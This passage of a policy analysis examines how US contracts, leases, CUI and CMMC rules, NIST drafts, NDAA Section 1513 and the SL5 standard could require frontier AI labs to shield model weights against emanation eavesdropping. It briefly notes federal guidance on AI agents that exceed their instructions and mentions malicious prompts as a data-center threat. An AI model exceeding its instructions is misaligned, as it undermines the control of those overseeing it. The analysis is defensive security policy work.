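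The department then asked industry for comments and received more than 1,100 responses. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants a more dynamic program that relies less on checks at a single point in time. Government-led evaluations and self-assessments continue during the pause. By late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The published complaints are about cost, complexity and inconsistent marking of CUI, so the reforms seem unlikely to add an emanation control. The defense authorization act's separate AI security framework is a more plausible place for one.

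Inconsistent marking would be a particular problem for weights. A lab depends on the agency to tell it what is CUI, and two contracting officers could easily disagree about whether a fine-tuned model qualifies.

### What an assessment costs and what it buys

In its 2024 rule establishing CMMC, the Defense Department estimated that an independent Level 2 assessment would cost about $105,000 for a small company and $118,000 for a larger one, including the annual statements of compliance over a three-year cycle. It estimated that a Level 2 self-assessment would cost about $37,000 for a small company and $49,000 for a larger one. The estimates exclude the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, because the department reasoned that contractors with CUI already had to meet them.

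The cost estimate for Level 3 is far higher because the department did count the engineering work. For a larger company, it estimated $21.1 million at the start and $4.1 million a year afterward. A frontier lab could afford this more easily than most contractors, but the estimates are based on typical defense firms, whose networks differ from a training cluster with many thousands of chips.

None of this money would pay for work on emanations. An assessor checks documents, interviews staff and tests the listed safeguards, but would not measure signals outside the building or judge whether a wall needed shielding. A lab could pass at Level 3 without learning anything about its exposure through emanations. It would be much better protected against network intrusion, which may well be the more likely way to lose the weights.

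The contractor pays the assessor but may recover part of the cost through overhead on some contracts. To limit this cost, a lab would probably put its CUI on a small separate system, which would leave the main cluster outside the assessment.

### Asking for more than the moderate level

Part 2002 sets the impact level for CUI Basic at no less than moderate for confidentiality. An agency can raise that level inside its own offices, but it can raise it for a contractor only through an agreement, so it cannot send a lab CUI and then demand stronger protection by letter.

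An agreement gives an agency much more freedom. A contract could raise the confidentiality level to high, and SP 800-171 would no longer be the limit. But that alone would not require an emanation review, because the high baseline also omits PE-19. The contract would have to include PE-19 or describe the review directly, and specify who would conduct it. Part 2002 does not provide for a CTTA or specify who should pay for the review.

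If a lab runs outsourced computing on an agency's behalf, Part 2002 treats the lab's system as a federal information system. The agency can then impose any additional requirements it sets for its own systems, which could include PE-19. The rule explicitly covers systems that serve both government and private customers, so a shared commercial cluster could qualify.

This part of the CUI rules is the most promising for protecting commercial weights, because it depends on what the system does and doesn't require the weights to be CUI. If an agency ran its CUI through a lab's model on a shared cluster, an emanation control on the cluster would also protect the copy of the weights there. The control would not cover the training cluster or other copies of the weights unless they were part of the same system.

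Even there, a lab that handles government information only incidentally, while selling some other product or service, does not operate a federal system. Part 2002 forbids agencies from requiring the same protection for these non-federal systems that they might give their own. Lawyers could disagree about whether a lab operates a federal system when an agency buys ordinary access to its chatbot. A lab could avoid the question by serving the agency from separate servers, as many cloud companies already do for government customers.

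## Defense contract clauses and federal land leases

The CUI rules leave protection above the moderate level to agreements between an agency and a company. The Defense Department has a contract clause on compromising emanations, and its contracting officers can use it without a new regulation. The government also owns land where companies want to build AI data centers, and it can attach conditions to a lease much as it can to a purchase.

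### The emanations clause, paragraph by paragraph

Under DFARS's *239.7102-2 Compromising emanations*, the process starts when the office that needs the equipment (the "requiring activity") tells the contracting officer which standard the equipment must meet, what markings it must carry, how the government will inspect it, and the date through which its accreditation counts as current. The standard can be a national one, such as TEMPEST/1-92, or one that another authority uses.

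The DFARS clause *252.239-7000 Protection Against Compromising Emanations* (2019) sets out the contractor's duties. Paragraph (a) requires the contractor to "provide or use only" information technology accredited to TEMPEST/1-92 or to another standard named in the contract. The word "use" extends this duty to computers that a lab keeps. Under paragraph (b), the contracting officer can ask for the documents that support the accreditation.

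Paragraph (c) lets the government run its own tests at the installation site or the contractor's facility, even on equipment that already has a valid accreditation. Paragraph (d) requires the contractor to correct or replace accepted equipment at no cost to the government if it proves deficient within a year of installation, unless a warranty clause in the contract provides otherwise.

The clause's testing and repair terms may not cover equipment that a company uses to provide a service. The testing right in paragraph (c) covers information technology "delivered under this contract", and the repair duty in paragraph (d) covers equipment the government has accepted. A lab that answers the department's queries from its own servers delivers only the answers. Paragraph (a) would still require it to use accredited servers, but it could dispute the government's right to test them. A contracting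 officer who wants tests inside the lab's data center should write that into the contract.

Testing at the contractor's site is the closest the clause comes to an emanation review, but the clause does not provide for a CTTA, a threat assessment or an inspection of the building. Ordinary equipment can pass a review if the fence is far enough away, whereas the clause requires accredited equipment at any distance. The clause could therefore cost a lab more than a review would and still leave an unfiltered power line undetected.

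### Whether the clause is limited to classified information

DFARS's *239.7103 Contract clauses* directs contracting officers to use the clause in contracts for information technology "that requires protection against compromising emanations". Neither that instruction nor the clause mentions classification, so on its face the clause is not limited to classified information.

The rules moved in 2026 but kept this feature. According to Miles & Stockbridge's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'*, the Department of Defense issued deviations from more than half the parts of its purchasing rules in December 2025, effective February 1, 2026. A deviation is technically a temporary exception, so the old text remains in the published code while contracting officers follow memos posted online. The department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation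 (FAR) Overhaul Part 39* emptied the subpart that held the emanation rules, which are now in section 240.373 of its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026). The department revised the Part 40 document in July, mainly to carry out the CMMC pause and a court order about Alibaba, but did not change the clause's wording.

Section 240.373 requires the contracting officer to get a determination, "for all acquisitions", of whether the information technology needs protection against compromising emanations. The requirement covers unclassified systems too. The determination for those is presumably almost always that they don't need protection, but the section does not prevent a finding that they do.

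A requiring activity would need a reason connected to its own work, and the lab's commercial loss from a theft would probably not be enough. The military's reliance on the model would be a better reason. A foreign intelligence service with a stolen copy could study it, find inputs that make it fail, and use them against the military's copy.

The Department of Defense's descriptions of the clause suggest the opposite. Its *Supporting Statement*, which justifies the clause's paperwork, gives the purpose as ensuring that computer equipment is adequate to safeguard national security information. It counted an average of 5,929 awards a year with the clause in fiscal years 2017 to 2019, held by 817 contractors. The department's *Information Collection Requirement; Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement; Part 239* (2024) describes the purpose more loosely, as ensuring that information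 technology is protected, and gives annual figures of 16,172 responses from 1,880 contractors.

The clause is clearly not rare. But the earlier figure counts contracts that contain the clause, and some contracting officers probably include it out of caution when nobody is buying TEMPEST equipment. The estimate of half an hour per response covers sending the documents but not the cost of getting equipment accredited.

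Labs would have two further arguments against the clause, one of which concerns commercial purchases. The instructions for several neighboring clauses expressly include purchases made under the simplified procedures for commercial products and services, but the instruction for the emanations clause does not. A lab selling its standard model could therefore argue that the clause does not belong in its contract, although the department could reply that "solicitations and contracts" includes commercial ones.

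The other argument is about which computers count as information technology. The statutory definition, which the Department of Defense repeats in its supply-chain rules, covers a contractor's equipment if the contract requires its use or if the contractor relies on it significantly to perform a service. It excludes equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally to a contract. Servers that answer the department's queries all day could well be covered, but the cluster that trained the model a year earlier for the lab's general business very likely is not.

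The department is willing to extend tools from classified contracting to unclassified work. National Law Review (2026) reports that a rule proposed in May would require companies with defense contracts or subcontracts above $5 million to submit Standard Form 328, the foreign-ownership form, even where no classified information is involved. The department could extend emanations requirements in the same way, though shielding a data hall would cost much more than filling in a form.

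### Applying the clause to a GPU cluster

A frontier training cluster consists of thousands of servers joined by switches and cable. TEMPEST/1-92 sets tests for individual devices, so the lab would need an accredited version of each kind of device it used. Specialist vendors sell TEMPEST versions of desktops, displays, printers and some servers. No accredited version of a current rack-scale AI server appears to be on public sale.

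AI servers are hard to accredit because an accreditation belongs to a tested configuration, and a new power supply or network card can change what a machine radiates. The servers also draw a great deal of power and need large openings for air or coolant, which makes them awkward to enclose in metal. Their designs change almost every year, so a server that passed testing might be a generation out of date by the time it shipped. The market would also be small. If a contracting officer put the clause in a contract for a GPU cluster and named only TEMPEST/1-92, the lab probably could not comply.

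The alternative in paragraph (a)(2), "other standards specified by this contract", is more flexible. The contract could name a standard for shielded enclosures, which are metal rooms or boxes that weaken signals by a set amount, and let the lab run ordinary servers inside. Because the statutory definition includes interconnected systems of equipment, a factory-built pod with its own racks, power filters and cooling could arguably be accredited as a single system. A permanent hall would be much harder to describe that way.

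The requiring activity must supply inspection requirements and an expiry date for the accreditation, which also needs a test method and a body that can apply it. Few program offices would set all this up for one purchase, so a published standard for AI enclosures would make this part of the clause far more useful.

The Department of Defense's clause on telecommunications security, 252.239-7016, is a better model for protecting a named place because it has a blank for the location that the contractor agrees to secure. It applies to classified information and to "sensitive" information, which it defines as unclassified information whose loss or misuse could adversely affect the national interest or federal programs. The definition does not require the government to own the information, so it might well cover frontier weights. The clause itself would not help, because it protects communications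 and requires approved communications equipment. But it shows that the department can write site-specific security for unclassified information into an ordinary contract.

A contracting officer who wanted a real emanation review could require one through a custom contract term. The term would name the halls, require a CTTA to validate the result, specify who may read it, and set out what happens if the lab disagrees with the countermeasures. It would also need to cover payment. The old industrial security manual let contractors charge TEMPEST work to the contract when the government had imposed it, but clause 252.239-7000 has no such provision. A lab would have to include the expected cost in its price, and under a fixed-price contract it would bear any overrun.

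### How the terms reach subcontractors

Labs sometimes sell to the government through other companies. Anthropic, for instance, offered its Claude models to defense and intelligence agencies through the software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business. In that arrangement, the lab's obligations come from another company's contract with the government.

The emanations clause does not tell a prime contractor to pass it on, whereas the telecommunications clause does. Prime contractors can write their own terms, and Boeing's *Tempest Requirements* (2004) is a useful example. It applied to sellers' computers that processed classified information and let the seller choose among four methods, alone or in combination:

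- equipment from a government list of certified products;
- ordinary equipment inside a shielded enclosure;
- approved installation practices, together with a controlled zone sized to the equipment's emanations or a test of the whole facility;
- equipment with test results showing that it needs less controlled space than the site has.

Boeing's requirements are closer to an emanation review than the government's own clause. The seller had to send Boeing the make and model of each machine, the radius of the controlled space, and the location of every unfiltered phone line, ungrounded power line, duct and water pipe that crossed its edge. Boeing also asked how many hours a month the seller would process classified material and whether an outsider could guess the schedule. The seller had to describe its corrective steps with target dates, and could not start classified processing until Boeing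 gave specific written permission.

Boeing wrote these terms for classified work, but with one change to the opening sentence, much of the text could apply to a data hall that holds unclassified weights. The questions about schedules would still make sense, since an eavesdropper who wanted to record a training run would want to know when it starts. However, a cloud company would have little reason to impose the terms on a lab's commercial sites unless its government customer insisted and paid, and it would not have its own CTTA to send.

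### The copy the government buys and the copy the lab keeps

In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement to deploy its models on the department's classified network. Deals like these give the department good reasons to protect a model, but only where it runs the model.

When a model runs on a classified network, a copy of its weights is kept in a building that the government has approved for classified work. That building may have had an emanation review, but the review does not protect the lab's original weights, which are stored elsewhere.

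The Department of Defense's standard cloud clause, 252.239-7010, has the same limit. It requires cloud contractors to maintain physical safeguards at the level set by the department's cloud security guide. Contractors must also give the government physical access to any facility that holds government data, for legally authorized audits and inspections, and must pass the clause on to subcontractors that provide cloud services. This right of entry is strong, but it applies only to facilities that hold government data.

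Weights are unlikely to qualify as government data, defined as material the government creates or obtains in its official business. A second category, "government-related data", covers material a contractor creates by processing government data, but excludes software code and algorithms "not uniquely applied to the Government data". A general model that also serves millions of private users seems clearly excluded, but weights fine-tuned on the department's files could count as government-related data. In that case, the lab could use them only to run the department's service and would have to hand them over or dispose of them as the contract directs.

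The department is also supposed to buy cloud services on commercial terms where it can. A proposal to buy chatbot access only if the lab shields its training campus would go against that policy. The case for shielding would be stronger if the lab served the department and the public from the same data hall, because government data would then be present. The lab could avoid that by using separate servers for the government.

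The parties could also agree to a broader contract that requires the lab to keep every copy of the delivered model's weights, including its own, at sites that have passed an emanation review. The obstacle is bargaining power, because the lab would have to want the contract enough to accept this term.

### What the Anthropic dispute shows about bargaining power

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest public example of what happens when the department and an AI company cannot agree on contract terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

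Anthropic challenged the designation in court. The government argued that the company's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

Section 240.271 of the Department of Defense's deviation, part of its purchasing rules, sets out one version of the supply-chain power. It covers national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons or military command. Before acting, a senior official must obtain a joint recommendation based on an intelligence risk assessment, determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. The official can then exclude a company from a purchase or stop a contractor from using it as a subcontractor. If the official limits disclosure of the reasons, the company cannot challenge the action in a bid protest.

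The supply-chain risk power is a poor fit for weight theft. The rules define supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system to spy on it or degrade it. An eavesdropper in a car park who copies weights has not yet subverted anything. An official could argue that the thief will use the copy to attack the military's system, but the definition may not allow that extra step.

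Even where it applies, the power only lets the department stop buying from a lab, not order it to shield its halls. Stopping purchases also ends the contract through which a review could have come. The requirement to consider less intrusive measures may be more helpful, because a lab facing exclusion for poor physical security could offer to accept an emanation review instead, and the official would have to explain why that was not enough.

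Both sides in the Anthropic dispute were able to refuse because the department had other suppliers and Anthropic had a large commercial business. A demand for shielding would probably be easier to settle than limits on how the military uses a model, because it mostly involves money and delay, which the two sides can share. But the department would have to want the lab's own copy protected enough to pay for it. Judging from the government's argument in court, the department seems to care more about holding its own copy on its own network and depending less on the lab.

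### Leases of federal land

A federal land lease can cover model weights that a defense contract does not, because the lease applies to a place. As landlord, the government can set rules for everything inside the building, including a tenant's private property.

President Biden tried to use this power in Executive Order 14141, signed on January 14, 2025. The order told the Defense and Energy Departments to find federal sites that companies could lease for frontier AI data centers. Lessees would have had to follow standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, and the order expressly extended these to model weights developed, used or stored at the site. The standards applied regardless of whether the weights were classified or who had paid for them. The order did not require emanation reviews, but a physical security standard could have included them.

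President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, before either department had leased a site under it. Its replacement, Executive Order 14318, mainly aims to speed up permits. It also directs the Interior and Energy Departments to offer sites for large data centers, and the Defense Department to lease land on military bases, subject to security and force protection considerations that concern the safety of the base. The new order has no term on securing a tenant's weights, so any such duty now has to come from the individual solicitation or lease.

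In July 2026, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) described plans for a 1.8-gigawatt AI campus on the former uranium enrichment site at Paducah, Kentucky. The department asked for offers in November 2025 and chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate the data centers and the power company NextEra to build the energy supply. The plans involve more than $100 billion of private money.

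The public commitments at Paducah are about electricity. The project is supposed to generate more power than the campus needs, and NextEra plans 2 gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage. The announcement includes no security terms for the data centers and does not mention model weights.

A second project may offer a better chance to require TEMPEST review. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) reports that in July the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease for a data center at its South Carolina site. An agency can add a security term most easily before anyone signs the lease. The NNSA also has staff who deal with classified facilities every day, so it is more likely than most landlords to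 know whom to ask for a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority (CTTA).

Large federal sites have the advantage of distance. The Savannah River Site covers about 310 square miles, so a data center there could be well over 100 meters from any public road. But distance alone does not make the surrounding land inspectable space. At Paducah, environmental cleanup will continue alongside the new campus, so workers and vehicles unconnected to the data centers will be nearby. The lease would need to specify who can search the land between the fence and the data halls.

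An effective lease term would require a review before the developer fixes the design, and repeat reviews when a tenant changes its equipment or the threat changes. Construction at Paducah is due to finish in 2031, which leaves time for the first review if the parties agree soon. Since private investors are paying for the campus, they would presumably pay for countermeasures too, unless the government accepted a lower rent in exchange.

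Brookfield would develop and operate the Paducah campus, and a lab would probably rent space from it, so the lab might never sign anything with the Energy Department. If the lease included a duty to protect weights, Brookfield's agreement with the lab would have to include it too. Brookfield controls the walls and the power supply, while the lab chooses the servers and knows where the weights are. A TEMPEST review needs information from both, so the lease should require Brookfield to secure the lab's cooperation.

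The government is limited in what it can require in a lease because developers can build on private land instead. Paducah offers existing transmission capacity, water and fiber connections, and a developer might accept a TEMPEST review to get them. It would be less likely to promise to install whatever a CTTA later recommends, under standards its engineers may not be allowed to read. A cap on cost, or a right to leave the lease if the review calls for major work, would make a lease with this requirement easier to finance.

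Even a well-drafted lease would apply only to the leased land. A lab that trained a model at Paducah would probably serve it from many other data centers, most of them private, and the lease would not cover the copies of the weights held there.

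## New federal security standards for AI data centers

Each contract or lease binds one company and needs its own emanation term. A federal standard for AI data centers would let the government write the term once and apply it to many agreements. No such standard exists yet, but NIST has published a first draft of part of one, and Congress has ordered the Defense Department to write security rules for the AI it buys.

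### What the common standards leave out

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a technology policy think tank, examines whether existing standards suit AI training. It surveys several that companies already use, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-53, SP 800-171 and AI Risk Management Framework. It also covers ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for running a security program; SOC 2, an audit scheme common among cloud companies; and the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

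FAI looked for places where the assumptions behind these standards fail at a single-owner, single-tenant data center that trains frontier models. For example, ordinary network defenses inspect traffic entering and leaving a site, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between the chips inside it. Long training runs also save regular checkpoints, which are portable copies of the model, so that they can restart after a fault. FAI found that the standards do too little to control access to these checkpoints.

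FAI concluded that current data center standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emanations outside classified settings. This is consistent with NIST's documents, since SP 800-171 and the SP 800-53 baselines all omit PE-19, the emanation control. FAI compared documents, so its finding is not evidence that any particular data center leaks.

FAI's proposed remedy would not close this gap by itself. FAI advises companies to start from NIST's high-impact baseline and apply an overlay, a published set of additions and changes that adapts a baseline to one kind of system. None of its near-term recommendations concerns emanations, so a lab could follow all of them without commissioning an emanation review unless the overlay included one.

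### NIST's draft for AI data centers

The AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy of July 2025, called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The item appears under a heading on data centers for military and intelligence agencies, so it was probably meant mainly to protect government data. It imposed no requirements on private labs.

NIST began by consulting. *Securing AI Data Center* (NIST, 2026) announced an online workshop for July 22 and 23, 2026, which NIST organized with the Defense Department's supercomputing program. Staff from that program were to chair a session on facilities and physical security. Only one talk on the agenda had "emanations" in its title, and it came from the private group behind the SL5 overlay.

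NIST then published the first part of its answer, draft SP 800-239, on July 27. In that draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) compared AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has a security overlay, and looked for threats that the overlay might miss. They divided a data center into four zones: computing, storage, management, and the access zone through which users and outside systems connect.

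The draft describes 14 groups of threats and challenges. Many concern software and networks, such as malicious prompts, tampered code libraries and attacks on the links between distant training sites. Others concern hardware, including firmware that remains after the operating system is reinstalled and graphics chips that still hold traces of one customer's data when the next customer uses them. Guo and Tomlinson treat trained models as valuable targets and name model theft by outsiders and staff as a major threat.

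The draft does not list compromising emanations among the threats, and it does not mention TEMPEST or PE-19. It does mention side channels three times. These are leaks through the by-products of computing, such as timing, heat or power use, and they include emanations. However, two of the mentions are about customers who share hardware or virtual machines, and the third is about passwords leaking from the small processor that administrators use to manage a server remotely. The analysis does not cover an eavesdropper with an antenna in a neighboring building, who would not need an account on the system.

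The recommended defenses have the same limit. Guo and Tomlinson suggest stronger gateways, closer monitoring, repeated identity checks, human approval of critical actions, fault-tolerant training and security planning from the design stage. They note that some high-security sites could cap the rate at which data leaves through the gateway. A cap would slow a thief copying a large weights file over the network, but it would not affect radio signals, which do not pass through the gateway. They also discuss confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted and isolated even from the data center's own operators. The chip must still decrypt the weights to calculate with them, and it emits radio signals while doing so.

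The draft omits emanations largely because it covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a separate "correlative initiative". An emanation review fits best in that initiative, which covers the distance to the fence, the wall materials and the cables that cross the boundary. There is some risk that neither document will cover emanations, because the signals start in the computing environment and escape through the building. The final SP 800-239 could prevent this with one sentence that lists emanations as a threat and refers readers to the facilities document.

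NIST could also act on the draft's call to categorize the security requirements of model weights. If NIST advised putting frontier weights in the highest security category, a security officer would have a reason to consider PE-19 even if the weights are unclassified.

Comments on the draft closed on September 25, 2026, and no revised version appears to have come out by early December, so an official who wants the final text to cover emanations may still have time to propose the change inside government.

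### Why a NIST publication binds no lab

NIST writes its security guidelines under a law on protecting federal agencies' own information. According to the draft, private organizations may use them voluntarily. Federal agencies can be required to follow a NIST standard, but no law requires a private lab to follow SP 800-239.

NIST also has little authority over TEMPEST. CNSS writes the emanation policies for national security systems, and NIST standards apply to those systems only if the officials in charge of them approve. NIST can refer to the CNSS policies, as it does in PE-19(1), but it cannot publish the classified limits or send a CTTA to a data center.

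It could, however, write unclassified advice with an agency that knows the classified material. One model is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST, NSA and CISA, the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity, published in October. It gives frontier developers ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that exceed their instructions. NIST took part through the center where Tomlinson works, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The practices do not cover eavesdropping, but the same agencies could publish a short guide explaining when a lab's site needs an emanation review and what a reviewer will want to know.

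Voluntary guidance often becomes binding. The law firm Wiley notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that federal purchasing rules and the government's cloud approval program require contractors to apply SP 800-53, and that some purchases require them to follow a NIST guide on supply chains. Wiley thinks SP 800-239 may also become binding, so it advised companies to comment on the draft.

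### The AI security framework in the defense act

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI. The secretary must then amend the department's purchasing rules, or take similar action, so that contractors have to follow the framework. The section is part of the annual defense authorization act that became law on December 18, 2025.

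The section applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered AI technology under a contract "or other agreement" with the department, so it covers cloud companies as well as labs. The words "other agreement" matter because the department buys some of its AI through "other transactions", flexible deals that are exempt from most of its purchasing rules. Changing those rules alone would not cover these deals, but the secretary's power to take similar action could.

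Section 1513 defines covered technology as an AI system that the department acquires and all the components involved in developing and deploying it. The listed components include model weights, source code, training data and the methods used to build the system. The definition does not depend on whether they are classified, which makes the section the clearest legal basis so far for protecting unclassified weights.

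Whether it reaches the lab's own copy is harder to say. A department lawyer could argue that the original weights are a component of the system's development, since the department's copy comes from them and the lab will build the next update on them. The lab could answer that work must take place under an agreement with the department to be covered, and that it trained the model earlier, with its own money, for the general market. In addition, the framework's stated aim is to reduce risks to the department from using AI, which is narrower than protecting the industry's secrets.

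The lab's argument looks stronger for a training cluster that never serves the department than for a data hall that does. The outcome is less clear if the department only buys access to a chatbot, because it may not have "acquired" a system at all. The secretary could settle much of this in the implementing rule by stating which copies of the weights a contractor must protect. A rule that covered every copy might face a legal challenge, but the statute would support it better than the CUI rules would support a similar demand.

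The framework addresses theft more directly than the department's supply-chain power does. It must cover the theft of AI systems and require protection proportional to the national security or foreign policy risk of the technology being stolen or tampered with. An official would not need to show that a thief planned to use the stolen weights against a military system.

The framework's top tier offers the strongest basis for requiring an emanation review. The framework must prioritize the most capable AI systems, and its strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". Some national security systems already need a CTTA review under CNSS policy, so the department could reasonably require one for a contractor's most capable model.

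This argument has two weaknesses. Congress wrote the top tier to reduce cybersecurity risks from "cyber threat actors", and a lab could argue that someone intercepting emissions with an antenna is not one. Under the section, extra requirements should also suit all of the department's software systems where feasible, which favors controls on code and networks over an inspection of one building. In the argument's favor, the section's title and opening sentence both refer to physical security, and the framework must cover "all relevant aspects" of security. The argument supports requiring a review better than it supports requiring shielding, which even a national security system may not need.

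The act also requires the department to weigh the benefit of each security requirement against how much it would slow AI development, and to tailor the rules to what a contractor does. A blanket order to shield every hall would be hard to defend under these provisions. Requiring contractors to have a CTTA review the site first, and to build only what the review justifies, would fit them much better.

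Section 1513 does not specify who pays. The framework must include a plan that identifies resource requirements and funding mechanisms, so the department could set aside money for reviews or for part of the construction. If the department does not, a contractor will presumably add the expected cost to its price, as it would under the emanations clause.

### What the Pentagon has issued since

The act sets no deadline for the framework. It required only a status update to Congress within 180 days, by mid-June 2026. By early December, the department appeared to have published neither the framework nor a proposed contract rule to carry it out.

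One likely reason for delay is the July pause in CMMC, the contractor certification program. According to the law firm alert *CMMC for AI?* (Crowell & Moring, 2026), the AI framework is supposed to become part of both CMMC and the purchasing rules. The department may want to settle CMMC's design before adding the framework to it, although the act requires that addition only to the extent feasible.

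A companion provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, ordered a department-wide AI security policy and a review of how well the department protects its AI, with a report due by August 31, 2026. According to Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, the report was to identify gaps and recommend any further powers or resources the department needs. If the department has too few CTTAs to visit commercial data centers, or doubts its authority to send them, this report was a good place to raise the problem.

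### Proposals for fiscal 2027

The next defense act could extend the framework. A draft from a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee would create a Defense Department program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a separate framework for deploying AI models rapidly. Judging by their titles, neither is about building security. The second may even discourage such security reviews, because a review that must finish before deployment could delay it.

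Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill aimed more directly at the labs. It would cover companies with Defense Department AI deals worth $100 million or more, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The defense secretary would have 180 days after enactment to issue rules requiring these companies to report their security measures, who has access to their model weights, and any unauthorized access or theft. The companies would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate and complete.

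The bill would require a company to report a theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it. This could cover theft by antenna, which the existing defense clause on cyber incidents may miss. That coverage might seldom matter, because an antenna leaves no entry in a server's log and a lab would probably never notice the theft.

The bill also provides for voluntary guidance to large AI contractors, and that guidance could recommend an emanation review. The bill's mandatory part covers disclosure. If the department's reporting form included a question about whether a CTTA had reviewed each site that holds frontier weights, a lab would have to answer it but could answer "no" and still comply. The answers would give the department a list of unreviewed sites, which it does not seem to have now. The sponsors may have to attach the bill's terms to the larger defense act for them to become law.

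### From a voluntary standard to an enforceable duty

Four steps could turn a voluntary standard into a duty that a lab can be punished for breaking, and officials would have to address emanations at each step.

The first step is an overlay, in which NIST or the Defense Department would add the controls AI data centers need, including PE-19, to an existing baseline. Adding PE-19 alone would not achieve much, because a lab could meet it on paper by describing how thick its walls are. The overlay should require a CTTA to review or validate the site, and should specify which halls the review covers and which changes to the equipment or surroundings require a new one.

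A contract clause then makes the overlay binding. The department would normally propose a change to its purchasing rules, take comments and publish a final rule, which can easily take more than a year. It can move faster with a deviation, as it did for much of its rulebook in 2026, or by putting the requirement into a single contract. The clause has to specify which copies of the weights it protects, who pays for countermeasures, how a dispute with the CTTA is resolved, and whether the duty passes to the company that owns the building, since a technical standard cannot settle these matters. A lab that rents its data hall needs its landlord's consent before it can promise a CTTA access to the landlord's electrical rooms.

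A CMMC assessor could verify that a CTTA had evaluated the data center's emanations, as inspectors do under the Defense Department's June 2026 checklist, but would not be competent to evaluate them directly. The government would need enough CTTAs for this to work. If the wait for a CTTA were long, the department would have to delay contracts or grant temporary waivers.

The last step is a penalty for false statements. A contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can be liable under the False Claims Act for three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, and the falsehood must be material, meaning it could influence the government's decision to pay. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered, so a lab's own engineers might expose a false certification.

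Liability would depend heavily on how the department worded the requirement. Suppose a lab certifies that it "protects against electromagnetic leakage", and a researcher later picks up a faint signal outside the fence. The lab could reply that its protection was reasonable for the risk, and a court would struggle to call the certification false. If the lab had instead certified that a CTTA reviewed Hall 3 and that it installed the power filters the review required, an investigator could check the review's date and look for the filters.

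## The SL5 standard: labs adopting TEMPEST measures themselves

A lab can shield its own building without a contract, a lease or a federal standard. If it adopts TEMPEST measures voluntarily, the legal status of its weights does not matter, and it can protect the original weights as easily as a copy made for the government. But the lab must make the decisions that a government reviewer would otherwise make. The draft SL5 standard is the most detailed public attempt to set rules for those decisions.

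### RAND's levels and the task force

The name SL5 comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND. The report identifies 38 ways to attack a lab, estimates how feasible each one is, and defines five security levels, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. A lab at Level 1 can stop amateurs, and one at Level 3 can stop cybercrime gangs. Levels 4 and 5 are meant to counter state-backed attackers, and a lab at Level 5 could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

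The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, hosts the SL5 Task Force. The group began work in March 2025 under Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive. It wants labs to have the option of operating at Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch within six months of deciding to, but it does not ask them to operate at that level now.

The task force published a preliminary draft, version 0.1, in March 2026. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of controls, so it covers only what a lab must add or change. The drafters chose its 43 controls because the buildings, hardware and staff involved take years to prepare. The *SL5 Control Catalog* names Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's cloud rules for Secret information, as the starting point for the full standard.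 PE-19(1), the stricter emanation control, appears to apply at that level, so later versions will probably keep it.

The acknowledgments name senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, a former security chief of Google DeepMind, and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency (NSA). The drafters caution that contributors do not necessarily endorse the contents, so the names show the labs' interest but do not commit the labs to anything.

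### The attacker and the network

Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts whose skills are years ahead of published research. The operation can run for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, using infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. The attacker could use insiders, tampered hardware, break-ins, network attacks and side channels, including emanations. The price of antennas and computing time would hardly matter. Academic teams are still far from recovering a model's weights at a distance, but their results are weak evidence of what an operation of this size could do.

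The SL5 standard is designed mainly for a lab that is close to fully automating its AI research. It assumes that such a lab would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The standard therefore describes a network with no outside connections, which supports training, development and internal use but cannot serve a model to the public over the internet. Thiergart's 2025 talk, *Security*, listed as an open question whether labs could continue running trained models (inference) at Level 5 at all.

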